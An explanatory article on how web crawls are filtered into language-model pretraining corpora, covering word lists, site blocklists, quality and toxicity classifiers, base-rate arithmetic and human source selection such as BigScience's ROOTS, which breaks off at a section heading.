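# Human curation of web-scale pretraining data, and why automatic filters miss subtle harm

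## How a web crawl becomes training text, and why people cannot read it all

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model processes an enormous collection of text, called a corpus, and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch, an algorithm compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and much else that the text contains. Post-training later teaches the model how to behave, such as how to answer questions and which requests to refuse.

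Much of the corpus comes from the web, and some of what people post there is hateful, biased, false or dangerous. Developers remove part of this material before pretraining. Programs do almost all of the removal, while people choose sources, write rules, label examples and check samples. But harm often depends on context, which programs that use little compute handle badly, and the corpora are far too large for anyone to read.

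In August 2026 Marin, a project that builds language models in the open, began pretraining its largest model yet. It plans to train the model on 18 trillion tokens over about three months (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) puts the range for recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, at 15 to 40 trillion.

### One page through the pipeline

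Suppose a dozen people on a small health site discuss how they came off opioid painkillers. The thread is in English and full of misspellings. It would be useful to someone in the same position, but it shares much of its vocabulary with pages that sell drugs. The thread has to get through roughly seven steps before a model can learn from it, and the order of those steps varies by developer.

The first step is the crawl, in which a program called a crawler follows links and saves a copy of each page. Most open corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2007 and gives its copies away. Its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. Large companies also run their own crawlers. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, describes a corpus that starts with about 1.2 trillion pages from the company's own crawl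 and adds roughly 300 billion from Common Crawl. Microsoft's crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners can tell crawlers to keep out, so the thread enters that corpus only if the health site allows it.

The crawler saves HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page. This HTML contains the thread along with menus, adverts and a cookie notice. Text extraction removes these and keeps the main text, but it loses some content. Microsoft AI found that many off-the-shelf extractors drop mathematics and code and keep the words around them.

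Next, a small classifier scores how likely the text is to be in a given language, and the pipeline keeps text that scores above a set threshold. *CuraWeb* (2026), an English web corpus, keeps pages that score above 0.5 for English. Around this point, most pipelines also apply a blocklist of web addresses and some crude rules about the text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes rules that filter out documents that are very short, very long or repetitive, consist largely of symbols, or contain common spam phrases.

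Deduplication removes copies, which are common partly because crawlers visit the same addresses repeatedly. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) announced 2.10 billion pages, of which only 479 million came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. To find exact copies, a program turns each document into a short fingerprint, or hash, and keeps one document per fingerprint. To find near-copies, programs usually use MinHash, which fingerprints many small fragments of each document and uses a sample of the results to estimate how many fragments two documents share. Microsoft AI sets the cut-off at a similarity of 0.8. If another site has copied the opioid thread, deduplication keeps one version.

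Then a quality filter scores what is left. *Olmo 3* trained its classifier using conversations with chatbots and plain-language answers to questions as good examples, and a sample of ordinary web pages as bad ones. Microsoft AI scored pages on educational value, factual reliability and writing quality, among other things, and dropped the bottom 70 per cent of its general English web documents. Such a filter could easily remove a rambling, misspelt thread that would help a reader in withdrawal, and could keep a fluent, well-organised racist essay, because the scores largely measure form and information.

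The harm filter is a separate step, and developers build it in different ways. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a multilingual open model from Switzerland, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages. A language model first converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. A small neural network, trained separately for each language, turns that list into a toxicity score, and the pipeline removes the 5 per cent of documents with the highest scores in each language. Commercial developers disclose less. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a public disclosure about the training data, mentions company-approved safety classifiers and describes the removal of illegal content in one general sentence. It does not give enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the filters would remove the opioid thread.

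In the last step, mixing, developers sort the surviving text into groups and decide how often to sample from each. *Olmo 3* divides its web pages into 24 topics and 20 bands of quality, giving 480 groups. Its developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted performance. Marin did much the same with 200 groups and just over 1,000 small training runs, according to Held. Depending on its group, the thread might appear several times in the final corpus or not at all.

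Three developers published counts of what their pipelines removed along the way.

| Corpus | Documents at the start | After the first large cut | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | 252.6 billion | 38.8 billion, after a site blocklist, text rules and an English filter | 9.7 billion, after deduplication |
| *CuraWeb* | 184.9 billion | 41.4 billion, after removal of exact copies | 39.1 billion, after a blocklist of spam and adult sites |
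| Microsoft AI, own crawl | 1.2 trillion | 794 billion, after policy, adult-content and site filters | 423 billion, after removal of exact copies |

Little of this shrinkage comes from removing harmful text. In *CuraWeb*, exact copies account for 78 per cent of the starting documents, and the list of spam and adult sites then removes about 5 per cent of the rest. A corpus can lose nine tenths of its documents and still contain most of the kinds of harmful text it started with.

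### What counts as harm

The most familiar kind of harmful text is abuse and hate, which includes insults, threats and contempt for a group of people. Researchers use the term "implicit hate" for contempt expressed without a slur or an open insult. Misinformation is false or misleading text, such as an invented cure. Sexual and illegal content includes pornography, fraud guides and pages that sell drugs. Text that encourages self-harm is usually counted as harmful too.

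Bias is harder to locate because it can be a property of many pages together. If nearly every nurse in a corpus is a woman, no single page is biased, so a filter that examines pages one at a time has nothing to remove.

Dual-use text has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has experimented with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Such text is often accurate and neutral in tone, so a classifier for abusive language would let it through.

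Text of all these kinds can be topical, meaning it discusses a harm neutrally or usefully, or toxic, meaning it promotes or commits the harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), the source of these terms, illustrates them with pairs of real pages. For self-harm, the topical page is a list of references for World Suicide Prevention Day, from the website of an international association for suicide prevention. The toxic page explains how to vomit quickly and quietly, on a website about soundproofing. A person who read both pages could sort them within a minute. A word list that contains "suicide" would remove the references and probably keep the page about vomiting, and a blocklist of dangerous sites would be unlikely to include one about soundproofing.

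### Where people enter

People do read some of the text, and they shape the programs that handle the rest. They enter at five points.

- They choose sources. Common Crawl has asked native speakers of certain languages to review the links that it adds to its starting list. Marin's developers take in only datasets whose creators license them permissively or explicitly allow model training. Microsoft AI built one part of its corpus from articles that magazines and long-form reading sites had already picked out.
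- They write rules. For *Olmo 3*, annotators worked out over several rounds which types of PDF document are unsuitable for the public, so that a filter for personal data would remove a bank statement and leave a conference paper with its authors' names and employers. The rules can now be ordinary prose. Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, describes a language model that follows a written specification of useful training data and replaces both the extraction step and the filters. Smaller, faster models trained to imitate it agree with it on 94.6 per cent of decisions to keep or discard.
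- They label examples, from which classifiers learn and against which developers tune their instructions to a large model. About 2,000 human labels went into tuning the instructions for the model that scores web pages about code at Microsoft AI.
- They check samples of what a filter has removed or kept. Staff at the same company inspected websites by hand to find those with large amounts of AI-generated text, and then excluded the whole site.
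- They decide disputed cases. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 web pages independently. Where the two disagreed, further discussion led to clearer guidelines.

At each point, a small amount of human work determines what happens to a very large amount of text. One blocklist entry can remove a million pages, and one mistaken label can cause a classifier to repeat the same error across the corpus.

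### The reading arithmetic

Marin's 2026 pipeline began with 18.71 billion documents, which Held puts at 25.25 trillion tokens. A heavy daily quota for a labeller is 250 passages. If each document counts as one passage, reading every document once at that rate would take about 75 million shifts, or 300,000 person-years at 250 shifts a year. Most careful labelling uses two readers per document, which would double the figure.

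The assumed pace of 250 documents in eight hours is generous. Marin's documents average about 1,350 tokens, or very roughly 1,000 English words, so a person would have to read more than 500 words a minute without a break, about twice the speed at which most adults read. Marin's document count is also low for a web-scale project, because it starts from 152 open datasets and other organisations had already filtered most of that text. At the same pace, reading the 1.2 trillion pages of Microsoft's crawl would take about 19 million person-years.

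Deduplication removed 2.33 billion of Marin's documents, but reading the rest would still take about 262,000 person-years. The reading would also have to continue as new pages are crawled. It would take about 92,000 full-time readers a month to read the pages at the 479 million new addresses in Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl.

One person can label 2,000 documents in eight shifts, or a random sample of 10,000 in 40. A small team can therefore estimate how much harmful text a corpus contains, or how often a filter errs, with a tiny fraction of the work of reading the whole corpus. To find the harmful documents outside the sample, the team needs a program that flags them, and the program will make mistakes.

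### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision and recall measure those mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful pages that the program flags. Most classifiers give each page a score, and developers set a threshold above which a page is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

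Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful pages are before filtering, and no threshold can change that. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of harmful pages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and it is run on two corpora of a million pages each. In the first, 4 per cent of pages are harmful, which is close to the top of the range that Mendu and colleagues measured for toxic pages in web corpora. In the second, 0.2 per cent are harmful, as might be true for a single rare kind of harm.

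| Per million pages | Base rate 4% | Base rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pages | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful pages flagged | 32,000 | 1,600 |
| Harmful pages missed | 8,000 | 400 |
| Harmless pages flagged | 9,600 | 9,980 |
| Precision | 77% | 14% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. It raises about the same number of false alarms, because nearly all pages are harmless either way, but in the second column there are far fewer harmful pages to set against them. As a formula, with *r* for recall, *b* for the base rate and *f* for the share of harmless pages wrongly flagged:

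precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is very small, precision stays high only if *f* is smaller still. A filter for a rare harm therefore needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, or most of what it removes will be harmless.

The 5 per cent rule in *Apertus* has a similar problem, because it removes the same share of documents however many are toxic. If 1 per cent of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four fifths of those removed are harmless, even with a perfect ranking. If 10 per cent are toxic, at least half of the toxic ones remain.

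Having people review every document the detector flags would take thousands of person-years. On a corpus of Marin's size with a 4 per cent base rate, the detector in the example would flag about 780 million documents, and reading each one once would take some 12,000 person-years. At a base rate of 0.2 per cent, it would flag about 217 million documents, which would take about 3,500 person-years to read, and reviewers would return six out of seven of them to the corpus as harmless.

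Another limitation of checking samples is that it measures precision more easily than recall. A reader can estimate precision by counting the mistakes in a few hundred flagged pages. Measuring recall requires finding the harmful pages that the detector missed, which are scattered among the pages it kept. At the 4 per cent base rate, about one kept page in 120 is harmful, so a reader would find two in a shift. At 0.2 per cent, about one in 2,500 is harmful, and the same reader would need ten shifts to find one. Developers can therefore know quite well how much harmless text a filter wrongly removes but have only a vague idea of how much rare harm it lets through.

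Developers and researchers have drawn four conclusions from these constraints. One camp relies on word lists, site lists and small trained classifiers, because only programs that need little compute can cover the whole corpus. Another wants people to choose and check the sources, so that less harmful text enters the corpus. A more recent approach is to have large language models read and label the text according to written guidelines, with people checking the labels. Some researchers would leave much of the harmful text in the corpus, so that the model learns to recognise it, and rely on post-training to keep the model from producing it.

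## The case for automatic filters: word lists, site lists and trained classifiers

A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read a corpus that a filter can process in days. *Dolma* (2024), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's three-trillion-token English corpus, reports that one filtering toolkit takes 122 hours of processor time per terabyte of text. At that rate, a server with 192 virtual processors can filter Dolma's 200 terabytes of raw files in about five days.

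Supporters of automatic filters cite other advantages besides this difference in speed. A fixed rule treats every page alike, and anyone with the code can rerun it and check the result. Changing a rule takes little work, so developers can try many versions. Pornography, slurs and spam usually contain obvious markers that even a simple program can find, and nobody has to read the pages it removes. Missing some harmful text is also tolerable, because post-training can teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

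*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) takes this position further than most. Its developers wanted trillions of tokens of English and ruled out labour-intensive human curation. They trained small models on their corpus and on the one described in *The Pile* (2021), which mixes web pages with books, technical articles and other hand-picked sources. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained on RefinedWeb averaged 59.8 per cent on a set of common-sense and science questions, against 57.9 per cent for the model trained on the Pile. This is good evidence that a corpus cleaned by machine need not produce a weaker model, though the questions did not test whether the model was less harmful.

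### Word lists

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe the best-known word filter in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They built a corpus called C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the text that Common Crawl released for April 2019. They removed every page that contained any word on the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

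The other rules in C4 are just as blunt. The program kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and any page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in code and rare in ordinary prose. It also dropped pages unless a language detector gave them at least a 99 per cent probability of being in English. About 750 gigabytes of text remained.

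The word rule ignores how often a word occurs and why. In the opioid thread from the previous section, one listed swear word from one of the dozen people would remove everything the others wrote. Raffel and colleagues had a reason to accept such losses. They wanted clean English to train a model on tasks such as translation and summarisation, and Common Crawl was producing about 20 terabytes of text a month. With that much text, a developer can discard many good pages and still have enough. This argument is weaker if the losses fall mainly on certain subjects or groups of people, as later researchers found they did.

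A word list has the advantage that outsiders can inspect it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) released a second version of C4 with every filter except the word list, so anyone can compare the two versions and see what the list removed, a direct check that few later filters allow.

Developers still use word lists and site lists. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes using the C4 rules to remove documents with toxic words and a blocklist to remove pages from certain sites.

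### Site lists and web addresses

RefinedWeb's developers filtered adult material by web address alone. They did not use word lists or toxicity classifiers on the text of a page, because they were concerned that word lists remove medical and legal pages and that classifiers remove too much writing by minorities. Filtering by address also takes very little compute, because the program can reject a page before it extracts any text.

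They started with a blocklist, often called UT1, from a university in Toulouse. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes it as a set of lists grouped by theme, which schools typically use to control internet access. People and automated programs contribute addresses, and its maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week.

The categories that RefinedWeb used contain about 4.6 million entries, including 4,516,478 for adult sites, 42,445 for phishing and malware, and 390 for hate and racism. The list can therefore remove a lot of pornography but very little hateful text, much of which appears on general-purpose sites.

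The developers tested the list on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73 per cent. They then manually checked every address with more than 4,000 matches and took popular blogging platforms and pop culture news sites off the list. Fewer than 100 domains were wrongly blocked, but they accounted for a significant share of the matched pages. By checking the largest sites first, a few people could correct much of the error in a list of millions.

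For sites that the list does not cover, the program looks for suspicious words in the address. RefinedWeb divides these words into three levels:

- A few words, such as "groupsex", block an address wherever they appear, even inside a longer string. This catches sites that disguise their names.
- Words such as "porn" block an address only when they stand alone as whole words.
- Words such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort" block an address only if at least two of them appear.

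The developers left short, ambiguous strings out of the first level because banning "ass" would also block "massachusetts". The two-word requirement protects medical and legal pages that have only one such word in the address. The address of a health site like the one with the opioid thread would probably pass all three tests.

Other developers have used site lists much more aggressively. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) extended the Toulouse list with any site where the share of pages containing banned expressions or dating-site names passed a low threshold. The developers set the thresholds by hand, deliberately favoured recall over precision, and acknowledged that the resulting list included many harmless sites.

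### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier compares a page with examples of good writing. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes an influential early version. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. OpenAI trained a simple statistical model to tell the two groups apart, then used it to give every page a score between 0 and 1.

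OpenAI did not keep every page above a fixed score. For each page, the program drew a random number, *X*, from a Pareto distribution, in which most numbers are small and a few are large. It kept the page if

*X* > 1 − *s*

A high-scoring page needs only a small random number to survive, while a low-scoring page needs a rare large one. In the version of the distribution that OpenAI used, the chance that *X* exceeds a value *x* is (1 + *x*)^−α, where α is a setting that developers choose. Substituting 1 − *s* for *x* gives

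chance of keeping the page = (2 − *s*)^−α

OpenAI set α to 9. *The Pile* used the same rule with α set to 3, which is far more permissive.

| Score of the page | Chance of keeping it, α = 9 | Chance of keeping it, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If the opioid thread scored 0.3, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of entering GPT-3's corpus. OpenAI used a random draw to keep mostly high-scoring pages but also some that were unlike the positive examples. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. When the Pile's developers tested their own classifier on a crawl, α = 3 kept 24 per cent of the text, and α = 9 would have kept 6 per cent. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) varied α to produce a series of training sets with different degrees of filtering.

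Later developers often preferred a fixed cutoff. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several kinds of quality filter and got the best results from a small fastText classifier, which runs quickly on ordinary processors. Its positive training examples were plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum and instructions with answers. The developers kept the top-scoring 10 per cent of documents.

These classifiers may remove some hateful or pornographic pages, because such pages often look unlike an encyclopedia or a helpful answer. But their scores are unreliable in difficult cases. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested two widely used classifiers on a small set of web pages that its staff had chosen to expose particular failures, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. It measured the chance that a classifier would score a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen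 bad one, so guessing would get 0.5. DataComp-LM's classifier got 0.65, and the one from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, got 0.52. Reflection AI's own classifier, trained on labels from a large language model, got 0.91.

Simple quality rules can also fail badly. Reflection AI applied a standard set, based on features such as length and the share of symbols, to the scientific, mathematical and programming pages it had chosen for Beam. They would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in each group. A rule that works on ordinary prose may be useless on pages full of equations. C4's curly-bracket rule has the same weakness.

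### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from text that people have labelled. Many open classifiers use comments published by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw's first large public dataset came from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with labels for insults, threats, obscenity and identity-based hate. Jigsaw later ran a public competition with about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting system that news sites used.

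A fastText classifier breaks a comment into words and short sequences, looks up a list of numbers for each one, averages the lists, and converts the average into a score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers until toxic comments tend to score high and other comments low. The calculation takes so little computing power that a developer can run it on billions of pages. But averaging discards almost all information about how the parts of a text relate to each other, which leaves the classifier little basis for telling whether the writer is making a threat or reporting one.

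Dolma's developers trained two of these classifiers on the Wikipedia comments, one for "hate" and one for sexual or other explicit content. Their pipeline split each web page into sentences, scored each one and deleted those above a threshold. This is less drastic than the C4 rule, since a page can lose its worst sentences and stay in the corpus. But the remaining text may have gaps. If someone in the opioid thread describes a relapse in crude language, the classifier might delete that sentence and keep the replies to it.

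Most sentences scored very close to 0 or 1. This is consistent with the claim that a classifier that takes little compute can easily identify explicit material, although scores near 0 or 1 can still be wrong.

The developers compared two thresholds by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on the text each one kept. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5 and 7.3 per cent of the text. A threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1 and 34.9 per cent, and the resulting models generally scored better on ordinary language tasks. The developers still chose 0.4, because their various filters removed mostly different text and the combined losses at the stricter setting would have left them short of tokens. They said that next time they would start with more web data and filter more strictly.

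### Perspective API

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. A developer sends it text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for related categories such as threats, insults and profanity. The service is free, covers 18 languages and, at its peak, handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter training text for language models.

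Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The people who labelled its training comments used a looser standard, which counted a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Jigsaw did not document who these people were or exactly how they worked, so outsiders cannot trace a strange score back to the labels.

It is easy to misread the score as a measure of how severe the abuse is. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it does not measure severity, or how many people would agree that the text is toxic. Jigsaw adjusts the scores using a set of texts in which half are toxic and half are not, and on the web the toxic share is far smaller. Even on a generous reading, in which 70 per cent of the texts scoring 0.7 in that balanced set are toxic, the same score means much less in a web corpus. With *s* for the score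 and *b* for the base rate, the chance that a text is toxic becomes

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*))

| Score | Half of texts toxic | 4% toxic | 0.2% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 27% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 80% | 17% |

These figures are for a text with exactly that score, so precision across all texts above a threshold would be somewhat higher. Still, a developer cannot sensibly take a threshold from another project. A careful developer would have people label a sample of the corpus, then calculate precision and recall at several thresholds before choosing one. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often used a convenient threshold such as 0.7 and did not always report it.

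Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, which is fewer than 100 English words, so a developer who submits whole web pages without splitting them is filtering on their opening lines. Jigsaw has also retrained the model without announcing every change. This undermines the argument that automatic filters are repeatable, although a word list saved on a developer's own computer avoids the problem. When researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number rated toxic fell by 49 per cent.

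Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests, but still did very poorly. Whether filters catch explicit abuse also depends on the language. For example, Perspective gave an English insult a score of 0.97 and its Hindi equivalent 0.10.

Google is closing Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will allow some later comparisons.

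The closure will not end Jigsaw's influence on filtering. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a classifier trained on 320,000 of Jigsaw's labelled examples, explicitly to match Perspective. Its developers tested it by measuring how closely its scores followed Perspective's on 50,000 web documents, so the test could not reveal mistakes the two shared. Detoxify, a widely used open classifier, was also trained on Jigsaw's data. Even RefinedWeb's developers consulted a classifier from the Detoxify project when choosing words for their address filter.

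### What developers disclose

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and their training data. They started from well-known leaderboards, which rank models by test results, and searched each report for how the developer dealt with harmful text. They identified eight strategies, and some models use more than one.

| Strategy | What the developer does | Examples in the survey |
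|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Uses only established collections such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Collects pages that people have recommended, for example by voting for links | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality filter | Removes pages that differ too much from trusted text | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text with a high toxicity score | Qwen, Dolma |
| Rules | Removes text that matches a word list or another fixed rule | C4, Gemma |
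| Site blocklist | Removes pages from listed sites | Falcon |
| Human in the loop | Involves people in building the dataset | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Applies an internal policy on harmful content | Gemini, Llama 3 |

For another ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, the survey found no mention of a strategy. Their developers may still have filtered the data, and Anthropic has at least experimented with filtering out weapons information. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are adaptations of models that other organisations pretrained.

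Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that disclosure had declined. The earliest reports they surveyed contain little about harmful text. Around 2021, a second group of developers described their filters and often released the code or data. More recent reports tend to be vague. The one for Google's Gemma models, for instance, mentions rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content" but gives too little detail to reproduce them. The developers of Apertus and Olmo 3, however, published detailed accounts of their pipelines in 2025.

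Reflection AI's November 2026 report on Beam describes over several pages, with formulas and experimental results, how the company reduced 245 billion web pages to a high-quality corpus, but it covers harm filtering in one paragraph. Reflection AI removed sexual and other explicit content and sensitive personal information, but the paragraph gives no thresholds or error rates. The company plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm, which implies that Beam's corpus did not go through them.

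European law requires some disclosure, but little of it concerns filtering. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, developers mostly describe their sources, such as the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped sites. They also give a general description of how they avoid or remove material that is illegal under EU law. Much contemptuous or misleading text is legal, so developers can complete the template without explaining what happens to it.

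### What post-training has to handle

If a pretraining filter covers only explicit content and personal data, post-training has to address everything else. Reflection AI gave Beam examples of harmful requests from every area of its safety policy, including attempts to trick the model, along with harmless requests that look suspicious. It then used reinforcement learning, with a judge model rewarding Beam for refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones.

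In the company's own tests, the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answers 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. The two goals conflicted during training. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model that Reflection AI used to teach Beam about safety became 8.3 per cent better at refusing harmful requests, in relative terms, and 10.5 per cent worse at answering harmless ones. A later stage reversed part of the gain and most of the loss.

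## The case for people choosing and checking the sources

An automatic filter starts with everything a crawler has saved and removes some of it, whereas supporters of human selection prefer to start with an empty corpus and choose what to add. They argue that a developer who picks good sources has less harmful text to find later, and that only people who know a language and a community can judge what that community's members write. Someone who has spent time on recovery forums could recognise the health site with the opioid thread as a good source and include all of it, even the swear words and misspellings.

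Selection can also fill gaps that filtering can't, because a filter only removes text from a crawl. If a group of people hardly appears in the crawl, or appears only in other people's descriptions, a curator can look for that group's own writing.

### What archivists do

Jo and Gebru (2019) make this case in *Lessons from Archives* by comparing machine learning datasets with archives, which have collected human documents for thousands of years. They place collection methods on a scale from "laissez-faire", where a developer crawls the web and takes whatever is there, to "interventionist", where trained staff decide what belongs in a collection. They do not think one end is always better, but they argue that text about people and society needs some intervention, because a collection made without it reproduces the biases of its sources.

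Interviews with staff at the Hoover Archives provide an example of human intervention in collecting documents. Committees set the collection's subjects in a mission statement, then write a more detailed policy on what to look for and where. Professional curators appraise each group of documents for fit with the mission, rarity, authenticity and potential value to later generations. They then go through the folders or single documents and may discard some for privacy or irrelevance. Archivists also record their decisions, which developers of training data rarely do.

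Jo and Gebru apply this to WebText, which OpenAI used to train GPT-2 and later to help shape GPT-3's quality filter. It holds 8 million documents, each linked from a Reddit post with at least three net upvotes. A 2013 survey found that American Reddit users were more likely to be male, young and urban, so the interests of that group shaped the corpus. Jo and Gebru propose a second collection, of American English from people who write little online, such as older people, rural residents and immigrants. Staff would approach community archives, record oral histories and send out collecting kits. Jo and Gebru did not build this collection or train a model on it, so they argue for selection without measuring its effect.

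### An audit of 205 corpora

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) provide evidence of what can go wrong when nobody reads the text. They recruited 51 volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages well, and examined 205 single-language parts of five public datasets that programs had built, mostly from Common Crawl. The volunteers took 100 random lines from each part, or all the lines if there were fewer, and one person labelled each line as correct, as the wrong language, or as not language at all. In the three datasets that pair sentences in two languages for training translation systems, the volunteers also marked wrong translations.

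In 15 of the 205 parts, not one line was correct. In 87, fewer than half were.

| Dataset | Parts audited | Correct lines, every language counted equally | Correct lines, weighted by size | Parts less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (translation) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl (translation) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix (translation) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR (plain text) | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
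| mC4 (plain text) | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

The difference between the two percentage columns helps explain why these faults had gone largely unreported. Most of the text in mC4 is in a few large languages, and nearly all of that text is good, so a random sample of the whole dataset looks fine. Developers had also tested their methods mainly on large languages. In mC4, much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

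Kreutzer and colleagues also tried to clean CCAligned with a language-identification program. In the parts that were less than half correct, the median share of correct text rose from 13.8 to 43.9 per cent, but recall fell by 77.5 per cent. For Lingala and Oromo, probably too few sentences survived to be useful for training.

The audit supports the general case for reading samples more strongly than it supports the claim that only speakers of a language can judge them. Volunteers who did not know a language well repeated some of the experts' work, and their results suggest that people can recognise a broken corpus without knowing its language well. On CCAligned, they matched the experts' verdict of correct or incorrect 79 per cent of the time on average, and on OSCAR they matched the experts' detailed labels 98 per cent of the time.

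Recognising contempt is harder, and the audit barely tested whether the volunteers could do it. They flagged pornography, which made up more than 10 per cent of the sample in 11 of CCAligned's languages, but found very little offensive text in any dataset.

### How volunteers built ROOTS

BigScience, a one-year research project that began in May 2021 and drew over a thousand participants, tried to involve human readers from the start. It trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on ROOTS, a corpus of 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project took 62 per cent of this text from sources that participants had chosen and 38 per cent from OSCAR, a web crawl that also featured in the audit.

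To find sources, BigScience ran events with local groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, and LatinX in AI. Participants described 252 sources in a shared catalogue, with at least 21 for each group of languages. They separately proposed 456 websites, which brought the total to 614 sites when combined with the home pages in the catalogue. The team took the sites' pages from 18 existing Common Crawl snapshots instead of crawling them again. It kept 147 sites after dropping those that were missing from the snapshots or yielded too little usable text.

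Volunteers then chose cleaning rules for each source, using a tool that showed documents before and after every step. In one case, a rule meant to remove menus deleted lines that recurred across a site's pages and left only 7 megabytes of text. When people read examples, they saw that the rule had deleted the articles. The site had changed its page addresses between crawls, so each article appeared at several addresses and its lines were repeated across pages, as menus are. When the team removed the duplicate pages before applying the rule, the site yielded 134 megabytes.

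BigScience used crawled text only in the 13 languages for which native speakers had set the filter thresholds. The filters removed 5 per cent of documents in Basque, 17 per cent in English and 49 per cent in Bengali.

Native speakers also edited the word lists, with instructions that differ sharply from the approach in C4:

- Keep only words that are associated with pornography and always have a sexual meaning.
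- Take out any word with a medical, scientific or everyday use.
- Take out all insults.
- Take out every word that refers to race or sexual orientation.

The filter removed a page only if such words made up too large a share of it, and it removed about 1 per cent of documents in each language. One swear word would not have removed the opioid thread. But a racist essay would also have passed, because the list targeted pornographic spam and none of the other crawl filters targeted hate. ROOTS depended on the choice of sources to keep out hateful text, but 38 per cent of the corpus did not come from chosen sources.

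One measurement suggests that choosing the sources helped. Even after filtering, pages from the crawl tended to contain a higher share of flagged words than pages from the catalogue. But the measurement covers only the words on the list, and Laurençon and colleagues did not train a second model on unselected text to see whether the selection made BLOOM less harmful.

### The Pile and its openly licensed successor

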